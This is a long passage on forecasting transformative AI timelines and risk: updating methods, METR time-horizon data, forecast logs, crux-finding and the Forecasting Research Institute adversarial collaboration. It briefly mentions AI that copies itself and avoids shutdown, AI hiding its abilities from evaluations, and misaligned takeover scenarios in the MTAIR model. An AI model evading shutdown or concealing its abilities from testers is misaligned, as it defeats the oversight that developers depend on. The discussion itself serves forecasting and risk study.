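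Forecasters can also count the same evidence repeatedly by treating each other's reactions to it as confirmation. Suppose two friends read a report that justifies moving from 20% to 33%, and both make that change. If each then treats the other's change as new evidence of the same strength, and they do this twice, both end up at 67%.

It is hard to tell whether something like this happened in November, but there was at least some independent thinking. Cotra checked whether METR's estimate was plausible by working out what it would imply. A model's capability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor,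 or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so she put today's figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The match is encouraging, although both figures rest on numbers from inside Anthropic.

Other evidence came from outside Anthropic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models, which other researchers can test too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputed the trend, using data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that their AI completes 80% of the time. Lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

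Some people who discuss timelines online say that forecasts there have become less independent. They say it is hard to argue for a later date with someone who expects to die within a few years, and that fear grows as it spreads through the community. These are impressions, and people who are losing an argument often have them. As an easy precaution, forecasters can write down their own credence before reading anyone else's reaction, then publish both that number and their final one.

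### Distress and abrupt decisions

The evidence that AI forecasts harm people's well-being is only anecdotal. One person who had gradually become convinced of the risk wrote that they had always wanted children. They found it hard to accept that AI would be the most likely reason for those children to die young, and had become more hesitant about having any. A reader of Ord's essay commented that parents of newborns now have "literally zero idea" how to guide their children toward a successful adulthood.

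Accounts like these show that forecasts can affect very personal decisions, but not how often people lose sleep, leave jobs or change family plans because of AI, or whether changing forecasts are the cause. Someone whose credence has stayed at 50% for years may well be more distressed than someone who moves between 5% and 10%. A useful study would ask a few hundred people every month about their credences, sleep and major decisions, then compare months when a person's credence jumped with months when it was high but steady.

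People's feelings also often differ from their conclusions. Sometimes the feeling is informative, as when Carlsmith noticed how frightened he expected to be of advanced AI and raised his estimate, but sometimes it isn't. The person who was hesitant about having children listed their reasons for resisting the case for AI risk and sorted them by whether they should affect a credence. They decided that disagreement among smart people should, but that wanting children, enjoying being contrary and disliking a prominent writer's style should not. They also noticed that they had distrusted worried AI experts for reaching such a convenient conclusion and worried non-experts for knowing too little, so they wouldn't have listened to anyone who was worried.

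The gap between feeling and belief is most dangerous when people act on a change in feeling as if it were a change in belief. For example, someone might give catastrophe a 10% chance for a year and do nothing about it, then see a frightening demonstration, move to 12% and resign from their job the next morning. If 12% is a good enough reason to resign, 10% almost certainly was too, so the change in forecast doesn't explain the decision.

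### The cost of changing too slowly

Updating cautiously also has a downside. Suppose someone is at 15% when the evidence supports 60%, and they close a fifth of the remaining gap every three months. After a year they are only at 42%. If the event was two years away when they started, they have prepared too little for half of the available time.

Cotra (2026) avoided this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On January 14, she had predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. By March 5, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the best model in January. The measurement was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and was still below her median. But she said after only seven weeks that her forecast looked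 much too conservative, rather than waiting until December to see whether it was wrong.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast more abruptly in November. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November 10, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They had estimated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, an outcome their model had given a very low probability. They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match this figure. The median date in the remaining futures was February 2027. It was later when the futures also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

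Filtering is a legitimate way to update, since it removes the possible futures that the evidence rules out. But the futures that remained were rare, and they may be unusual in ways unrelated to the real world. The team looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Rough agreement among several methods is a better reason for a large change than one striking result, although at least one of these methods also used Anthropic's own figures. If the new view is right, spreading the change over a year would only have prolonged the old error.

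### Planning for both early and late arrival

Ord recommends planning for the whole distribution of timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. He divides Kokotajlo's earlier forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. The next term was the most likely, but anyone who planned only for that term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong about the timing.

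He warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, when only blunt emergency measures will be left. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem of betting on an early date when they mean to hedge against one.

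If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will have changed by then, perhaps with different leading companies, much higher unemployment and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Ord concludes that people should rely less on plans tailored to today's politics and spend less time following daily AI news. He also thinks they should consider work that takes years to produce results, such as training students or starting an organisation. For example, he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

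In his calculation, a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the best quick alternative is worth half as much as the book, his credence would have to rise from 20% to above 50% before he should drop the book. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. The other consideration against a slow project is that few people work on AI safety now, so work done today may be worth more than work done later.

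But strong evidence can still upset a plan based on a broad distribution. Ord wrote before METR's report. Someone who now gives a 70% chance to arrival within five years should count only 30% of the book's value, so the book would need to be more than three times as good as the alternative. Broad planning is also easier for a funder, who can support twenty projects with different deadlines, than for a person with one career. People can still cooperate, with some preparing for 2028 and others for 2040, but this fails if everyone switches at once.

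### Writing down what would change a forecast

It is harder for people to fool themselves if they state in advance how they would respond to different results. Greenblatt did this a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He predicted the model would have a time horizon of 2.75 hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. He said a time horizon of more than six hours would be a sign that 2025 was a year of very fast progress. A result below the trend would count strongly against fast progress, though he noted that two hours and three hours are hard to tell apart.

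METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That was a little below his prediction and far below six hours, so by his own standard GPT-5 should have changed his view only modestly. When he lengthened his timelines soon afterwards, a reader at Redwood Research asked whether he was overreacting to a single model. He replied that most of the change came from the rest of the year, and that the release had only prompted him to write it up. His earlier prediction makes this reply easier to believe.

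A list of tests covers only the evidence someone anticipated. It also needs a measure that will still work when the result comes in. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and two of the three numbers in Cotra's January forecast are above that limit.

### Greenblatt's log of forecasts

Forecasters who log each forecast with its date and reasons can score it later. Greenblatt's published posts can serve as such a log because they repeatedly give his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the start of 2029.

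| When | By the start of 2029 | By the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% |
| Spring 2026 | about 26% | over 50%, for a slightly weaker milestone |

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes the first change. At the start of the year, Greenblatt thought companies might greatly expand reinforcement learning and reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. There had been no big jump, though the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days. He expected it to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

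A doubling time of 170 days turned out to be too long. Starting from GPT-5's result, it gives a horizon of about five hours six months later, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at that point. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between, but other estimates also show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, while doubling every 170 days gives a little over fourfold.

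Another entry, still open, is Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast, which gave about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. For that to happen, the length of tasks AI could complete at that reliability had to double every 96 days. By May 2026 the record was 3.1 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, by the start of 2028 now requires a doubling roughly every 105 days. Greenblatt later estimated that the length of tasks AI completes half the time had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, almost exactly that pace. So 25% now looks too low, but METR may not be able to measure tasks that long, as he had warned.

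The log is most useful for finding which premise was wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) identifies one. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, possibly more than 100. He had understood that companies can train models more easily on such tasks, but he had underestimated how much it helps that a model can write its own tests while working and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes.

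He also recorded evidence on the other side, noting that the models still had poor judgement and that it was improving more slowly than their other skills. He said his numbers weren't stable, and that in the week before publishing he had moved back toward a later date just from thinking more. He expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, and that has held up well so far.

Going from 25% to 15% and back up to 26% isn't suspicious. The squared changes add up to 0.022, while someone who starts at 25% should expect them to add up to 0.1875 by the time the question is settled. It is too early to say whether the cut to 15% was a mistake. If AI automates its own research by 2029, 25% will score better, and otherwise 15% will. The two have the same expected Brier score if the true chance is 20%.

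Because the entries have dates and numbers, other people can check them against each other. One reader noticed that the newer trend moved the projected date for month-long tasks forward by only about six months, while Greenblatt's median for automated research had moved by about two years, and asked what explained the rest of the shift. That question would have been much harder to ask if Greenblatt had said only that AI seemed to be moving faster.

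The choice of measure affects the score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Forecasters who use this benchmark should therefore predict the doubling time as well as the horizon on a given date.

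### Reviews on fixed dates

Regular reviews give people a reason to ignore most news in between. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. In the first of these updates, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the second review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in mid-August, after other projects had delayed it. Their dates were only slightly earlier, but they felt more confident and had found a method they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A review that barely changes a forecast can still be worthwhile if it improves the reasons for it.

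Then METR's report appeared, and the team rightly published a large revision five days later instead of waiting for the next quarter. But they warned that they had worked quickly and might have made modelling errors, so a follow-up review a few weeks later would make sense. One workable rule is to review every three months, and immediately after any event rated below 5% likely in the last forecast. Forecasters who make small, frequent updates can keep doing so, since Atanasov and colleagues found that such people were the most accurate, but they can save the larger questions about jobs and projects for the review.

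### Changing credences quickly and commitments slowly

People can reverse a change in credence more easily than they can undo resigning, selling a house or closing a research programme. It therefore makes sense to update a credence as soon as the evidence arrives but to wait before taking steps that are hard to reverse. In the meantime, people can take smaller steps, such as asking for unpaid leave or spending two weeks on a new project.

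The wait should depend on how much time the new forecast leaves. A month is less than 1% of ten years but about 4% of two years. Someone who waited a month after METR's report before deciding whether to resign could have read several important responses that weren't yet available on November 6. Davidson considered the evidence for earlier automation strong, but the evidence that progress would then keep accelerating more moderate. Two days later, Kinniment and colleagues published their tests of public models, and Naam's objections followed a day after that.

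Waiting can also close off options. A job offer may expire, and a couple who keep postponing a decision about children may eventually lose the choice. People who wait should therefore set a date for deciding. On that date, they can ask whether the new plan is still better after accounting for what they would lose by starting again, and whether it would still be better if their credence should have changed only half as much. If the answer to both is yes, they should switch.

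## Finding the points on which people disagree

When two people have very different forecasts, it is more useful for them to look for cruxes, the claims that would change at least one of their forecasts if settled, than to argue about other claims. They might spend hours disputing whether AI will speed up American economic growth by 2030, for example, even though neither would revise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after learning the answer. People have tried to find cruxes through structured conversation, arithmetic, long lists and, in one case, an eight-week study.

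### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit known for its workshops on reasoning, taught a method called double crux for two people who disagree. They first state their disagreement precisely enough that evidence could bear on it. Each then goes through their own reasons and asks, "If this turned out to be false, would I change my mind?" Many reasons fail this test, because the person would hold the same view without them. The pair then look for a double crux, which is a claim that would change one person's mind if it were true and the other's if it were false. If they find one, they look for evidence on that claim instead of the original question. If the claim is just as hard to settle, they repeat the steps.

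In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil named a claim about automated AI research that, if true, would bring Erdil most of the way to Kokotajlo's view. The claim is a double crux only if Kokotajlo would also change views substantially on learning that it was false.

Gregory Lewis objected to double crux in 2017, arguing that most considered views rest on many reasons of modest weight, so losing any one of them wouldn't overturn the view. This seems right about AI risk, where a single estimate may depend on dozens of claims. But one claim can still change someone's estimate somewhat, and you can work out by how much with simple arithmetic.

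### What a crux is worth

Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance. They would give it 50% if a certain claim were true and 10% if it were false. Today's credence has to be the average of the two, so:

20% = P(claim) × 50% + (1 − P(claim)) × 10%

The only probability for the claim that fits these answers is 25%. If the same person says the claim is 60% likely, their answers imply a 34% risk of catastrophe, so at least one of the four numbers has to change. People also break the rule when they say that they would be more worried if the claim were true and also more worried if it were false.

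One measure of how much the claim matters is the expected belief movement, which for the same numbers is 0.25 × 0.30² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.03. The person's total uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so settling the claim should remove about 19% of it. The table compares this claim with two others for the same person.

| | Chance it is true | Risk if true | Risk if false | Share of uncertainty removed |
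|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 25% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| Claim B | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 3% |
| Claim C | 60% | 22% | 17% | 0.4% |

Claim B would be by far the most frightening if it were true, but it will probably turn out to be false, and then the person learns almost nothing. People tend to offer claims like B when asked what would change their mind. Claim C hardly matters, although claims like it fill the news.

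### Mowshowitz's list

In *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz (2023) tried to list every question that might affect someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AGI. The opening sections alone contain more than 200 questions, arranged as headings with sub-questions. Mowshowitz still called the list "highly incomplete" and advised readers not to read it straight through.

The first two sections discuss what would count as a catastrophe. Possible cases include humanity never leaving Earth, a permanent dictatorship taking over, and people choosing to die out slowly and pleasantly. Mowshowitz cites a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly about most of 20 such scenarios. Two people who quote different probabilities of "doom" may therefore expect much the same future and disagree about whether it is bad.

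Later sections cover what would happen if AGIs controlled the future, whether people could shut down an AGI that had escaped control, and how much of an advantage intelligence gives. Many questions have the form "how likely is X, given Y?" Mowshowitz warns that people often arrive at these questions by starting from a good outcome and working backward to what it would require. Someone who wants to understand the future, rather than find where people disagree, would do better to imagine Y and ask what happens next.

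He had hoped to end up with a few core questions, and he found it informative that he couldn't. He wrote that "there is no compact central disagreement" but many disagreements that affect one another, and that different people emphasise different ones.

The length of the list is weak evidence that the disagreement is spread across many questions, because a question qualified if changing someone's mind about it could plausibly affect their estimate. Nobody weighted the questions, so the list would look the same if three of them accounted for most of the disagreement. Many of the questions also overlap. Someone who thinks that intelligence far above the human level brings enormous power will probably give worrying answers about persuasion, escape and shutdown, so dozens of entries may reflect one underlying difference. Somebody would have to ask people for numbers to find out how much each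 question contributes.

### Disagreements about how to reason

Some disagreements may remain even if two people agree on all the facts. Aryeh Englander's *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* lists four that concern how to form beliefs or make decisions. Englander had studied these debates for several years, partly for a PhD, but says the list is based on impressions from reading, not a rigorous method.

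One point of disagreement is whether a chain of reasoning can justify serious worry before there is experimental evidence or a proof. Englander finds that philosophers tend to say yes and engineers tend to say no, with many exceptions. Another is whether to reason from the details of AI or from what happened in broadly similar cases in the past. People who prefer to reason from past cases have to agree on which ones are similar, and they often don't.

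The third point is how far to defer to other people. Englander notes that forecasts would move closer together if everybody deferred more, and would probably spread out, toward both alarm and dismissal, if everybody deferred less.

The last is tolerance for risk, which, unlike the others, needn't affect a forecast. Two people who both give catastrophe a 5% chance can disagree about whether to slow AI down, and no evidence about AI will settle that. A commenter suggested adding whether it would be acceptable for a more advanced kind of being to replace humanity. Englander agreed that this matters to some people but doubted that many hold the view.

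Double crux works poorly for differences like these. If one person trusts a theoretical argument and the other wants a demonstration, they can understand the argument in the same way and still change their views by different amounts.

### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

The most careful attempt to measure the cruxes followed a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI risk.

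So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together to find the source of their disagreement. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. It also recruited eleven "concerned" people whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Because the institute chose people for disagreeing,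 the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute asked the sceptics to read Karnofsky's posts on the most important century, and most sceptics questioned AI risk experts in three group sessions. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes.

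The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy near zero for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
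| Raised their estimate | 5, plus one who fixed a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

Little of the already small convergence came from the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected.

The strict definition explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

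### The best short-term cruxes

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

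Some of the answers were inconsistent. Of 647 sets of forecasts, six were still impossible after the researchers had asked for corrections, and seven more implied that a "no" would make catastrophe certain or impossible. The researchers dropped all thirteen. These were only 2% of the total, which suggests that people can do this kind of forecasting coherently, though their forecasts can still be wrong.

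The table gives the median answers to five of the questions.

| By 2030 | Chance of a yes: sceptics | Chance of a yes: concerned | Risk after a yes: sceptics | Risk after a yes: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
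| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions with a logarithmic version of the calculation above, because they thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. On their scale, Claim A would be worth about 17% of a perfect question. The best question for the concerned group, about the alignment researchers, was worth 2.4% to that group's median member. The best for the sceptics, about superforecasters, was worth 1.2%. The question each participant ranked highest was worth more, at 5.3% for the median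 concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included two that people argue about a great deal, whether US growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

Both groups may learn from the answer to a question without moving closer together, so the researchers also calculated how much each answer should narrow the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant. The METR question was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs. For that question, the median pair on this measure was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

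| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart and a no would bring them closer. The researchers combined the two probabilities of a yes into one of about 22%. At that probability, the gap would average 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which the researchers present as 1.2 points. By either measure, the answer to one of the best questions anyone could find would, on average, leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

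The gap shrinks on average only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is. Yael's expected future estimate is 22.9% if a yes has a 31.5% chance. If the chance is actually 22%, Yael is more likely to get the reassuring answer, a no, than they think. If both gave a yes the same chance, neither's average estimate would change, and the average gap in points would stay the same unless one of the answers reversed which of them had the higher estimate.

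The same reasoning explains why the question about alignment researchers should push people's estimates further apart. Riley, who was concerned, gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and would lower his or her own from 30% to 15% if they did. Claire, a sceptic, gave a 1% chance that they would, and wouldn't change her own estimate either way. If Claire's forecast of what the researchers will do is closer to correct, Riley's estimate will probably rise to about 34%.

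The medians also don't show the disagreement within each group. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points if METR found the dangerous abilities. But Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would hide its abilities, so one that displayed them would probably be safe.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, both groups could mostly reproduce the other side's best arguments. The researchers call this moderate evidence in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion, and moderate seems closer. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's view left out that group's first argument, that many things have to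 go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics thought that many things have to go wrong for it to die out. Splitting either outcome into steps makes it look unlikely, as with the forecasts for 2043, so the sceptics had missed a large part of the dispute.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Part of the reason is Carlsmith's limit, by which a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. One sceptic discovered this limit on a call during the study. They put the chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast at about 50%, with any change almost certainly upward. They then realised that their forecast must be too low and multiplied it by ten, which still left it far below one in a million.

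Expectations about the longer term mattered more. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before businesses and governments adopted new AI capabilities.

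When the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The researchers take this as a sign that the groups disagree largely about timing. That is partly true, but the groups could also reach similar totals while fearing quite different disasters. The set included a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being as well as extinction, and the sceptics thought the lesser disasters much more likely. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% for the sceptics and 12% for the concerned group.

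The researchers' last explanation is that the groups reason differently about much more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each group would update if people who reason as it does changed their minds, but much less if the other side's experts did. This fits three of Englander's four proposals closely.

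It is unclear whether these are general habits. One commenter pointed out that the concerned group may trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which the study didn't test. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while people who expect continuity can cite the historical record. A third replied that an argument that fails to persuade proven forecasters probably isn't good enough. Their rejection would be strong evidence against the argument if they usually accepted good arguments of this kind, but almost no evidence if they reject nearly all long arguments about the future, sound or not.

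### What has happened since 2023

At least one of the questions now seems to have been answered. Participants had forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. For the question to formally resolve as "yes", a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from an AI system.

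The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Both groups thought it unlikely, but the people less worried about AI forecast its progress in mathematics better. This is only one question, and a likelihood ratio of 2 in the sceptics' favour shouldn't change anyone's view of them very much.

By their own forecasts, the participants should hardly have changed their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The concerned group's medians were 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, so if anything its members expected a yes to make them slightly less worried. Patel, by contrast, brought his date for superintelligence forward by years, largely because of mathematics. These reactions are compatible, because an event can be strong evidence about when powerful AI will arrive but weak evidence about whether it will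 kill everyone.

Somebody would have to ask the same 22 participants again to find out whether their views really changed so little. The institute's later panel can't settle this, because it is a different group answering different questions.

The study gives some reason to doubt people's predictions about how they would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered them within weeks because of political attention to AI. Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below where the group had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

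Most of the other questions run until 2030. Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers in the question about alignment researchers, now gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, so he looks unlikely to make that question resolve yes. The participants' conditional forecasts are public, under aliases, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so anyone can score them as the questions resolve.

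### Whether the collaboration worked

The study did not produce agreement. Participants spent roughly 1,200 hours on it in total, judging by the median hours, and the sceptics' median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points.

It may be a mistake to expect agreement, though. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their collaborator's did. Scientists in these projects can often run an experiment that both sides helped to design. The 22 participants had no experiment and mostly exchanged arguments that were already public, so they had less reason to change their minds.

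The study did better as a search for the source of the disagreement. It gave people good reason to stop treating short-term growth figures as a test of AI risk. People often debate whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the groups did disagree about that, with median probabilities of 2% and 43%. The study also turned up a dispute that few had noticed, about what such growth would imply for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants said it would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would be a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would be a sign that people had managed to control it.

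The study was less successful at identifying the rest of the disagreement. "Worldview" covers whatever the questions didn't explain, and the researchers didn't test it directly. With only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking is also unreliable. When the researchers redrew their samples at random, a few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

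The results are consistent with Mowshowitz's view that there is no compact central disagreement, but they don't establish it. The study measured each question separately. If ten unrelated questions each narrowed a gap by 5%, together they would narrow it by about 40%. If all ten were signs of the same thing, such as how soon AI starts to act against its developers' wishes, learning all the answers might narrow the gap little more than learning one would. To tell these cases apart, the institute would have needed forecasts for combinations of answers, and ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations.

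## Argument maps, probability models and automated extraction

Mowshowitz's list of cruxes contains hundreds of questions, but it doesn't record how the answer to one should change the answers to the others. People have tried to record these connections with diagrams, probability models and, more recently, language models that extract arguments from what people have said. A small diagram can take an afternoon to make, while a detailed model can take weeks and starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished.

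### A small argument map

An argument map is a diagram showing which claims support or oppose others. Here is a map of part of the debate about automated AI research. Each indented claim supports (+) or opposes (-) the claim it is indented under.

- AI will soon do most AI research
  - (+) Computers can check most of the results
    - (−) Somebody still has to define what counts as a better model
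      - (−) Several scores would do, such as how well a model predicts new text
  - (+) Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate
    - (−) The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it covers other companies' models too
  - (+) Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026
  - (−) AI shows little sign of asking powerful new questions
    - (−) AI companies mostly need to know which recipe trains a better model

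In prose, a reader has to remember that the reply about scores answers the worry about defining "better" and not the worry about powerful questions. People seem to forget these links before they forget the claims, and the map preserves them. It also shows what follows if a reply fails. For example, if none of the proposed scores works, the objection they answer is unanswered again and the first reason gets weaker, but the rest of the map doesn't change.

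The map doesn't show how strong each link is. A plus sign looks the same whether the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 or 10. The map also doesn't show that two supporting claims on separate branches both rely partly on Anthropic's own figures. Whoever draws the map can fix this by adding "Anthropic's figures are accurate" under both claims, but only if they notice the shared reliance.

Mapmakers also have to decide what an indent means. *Argdown*, a machine-readable notation, uses plus and minus signs much like those above to show support and opposition. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 master's thesis on automating this work, keeps the notation but uses it to show causes, so that software can turn the map into a belief network. This can reverse the direction of an arrow. For example, METR's report supports the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but if anything,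 the speed-up caused the report.

### Whether mapping improves reasoning

Much of the evidence that mapping helps comes from classrooms. In 2018, Simon Cullen and colleagues published a study of a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments from philosophy texts. The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. A gain of that size would move an average student to about the 76th percentile. Markers who didn't know which group had written each essay also rated the seminar students' essays higher.

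The researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, though, and the students also worked in small groups and got individual feedback, so something other than the maps could have helped.

An earlier study by Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart tested something closer to what a reader of the AI debate would do. They gave some students an argument as a map and others the same argument as text. The students who read the map remembered more of the argument but didn't understand it better.

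Neither study tested whether maps help people make forecasts or follow a dispute that changes every few months. It seems reasonable to expect a map to help with memory, but there is much less reason to expect that drawing one would bring two people who disagree about AI risk closer to agreement.

### The MTAIR project

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of the main disagreements about AI safety. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, who also wrote the list of meta-cruxes, then led a larger team that tried to extend the map into a model that could calculate probabilities. The team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes the result.

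Each node in the model is a hypothesis or a quantity that people disagree about. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI will pursue goals of its own affects how likely it is to modify itself or design a successor. That affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of a catastrophe.

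The nodes belong to modules. One contains analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. Others cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly its abilities would then grow, and whether training might produce a system with its own goals. Another covers how safety research could help. The final modules cover the disasters, including takeover by a misaligned system and a gradual loss of control in which no single system seizes power.

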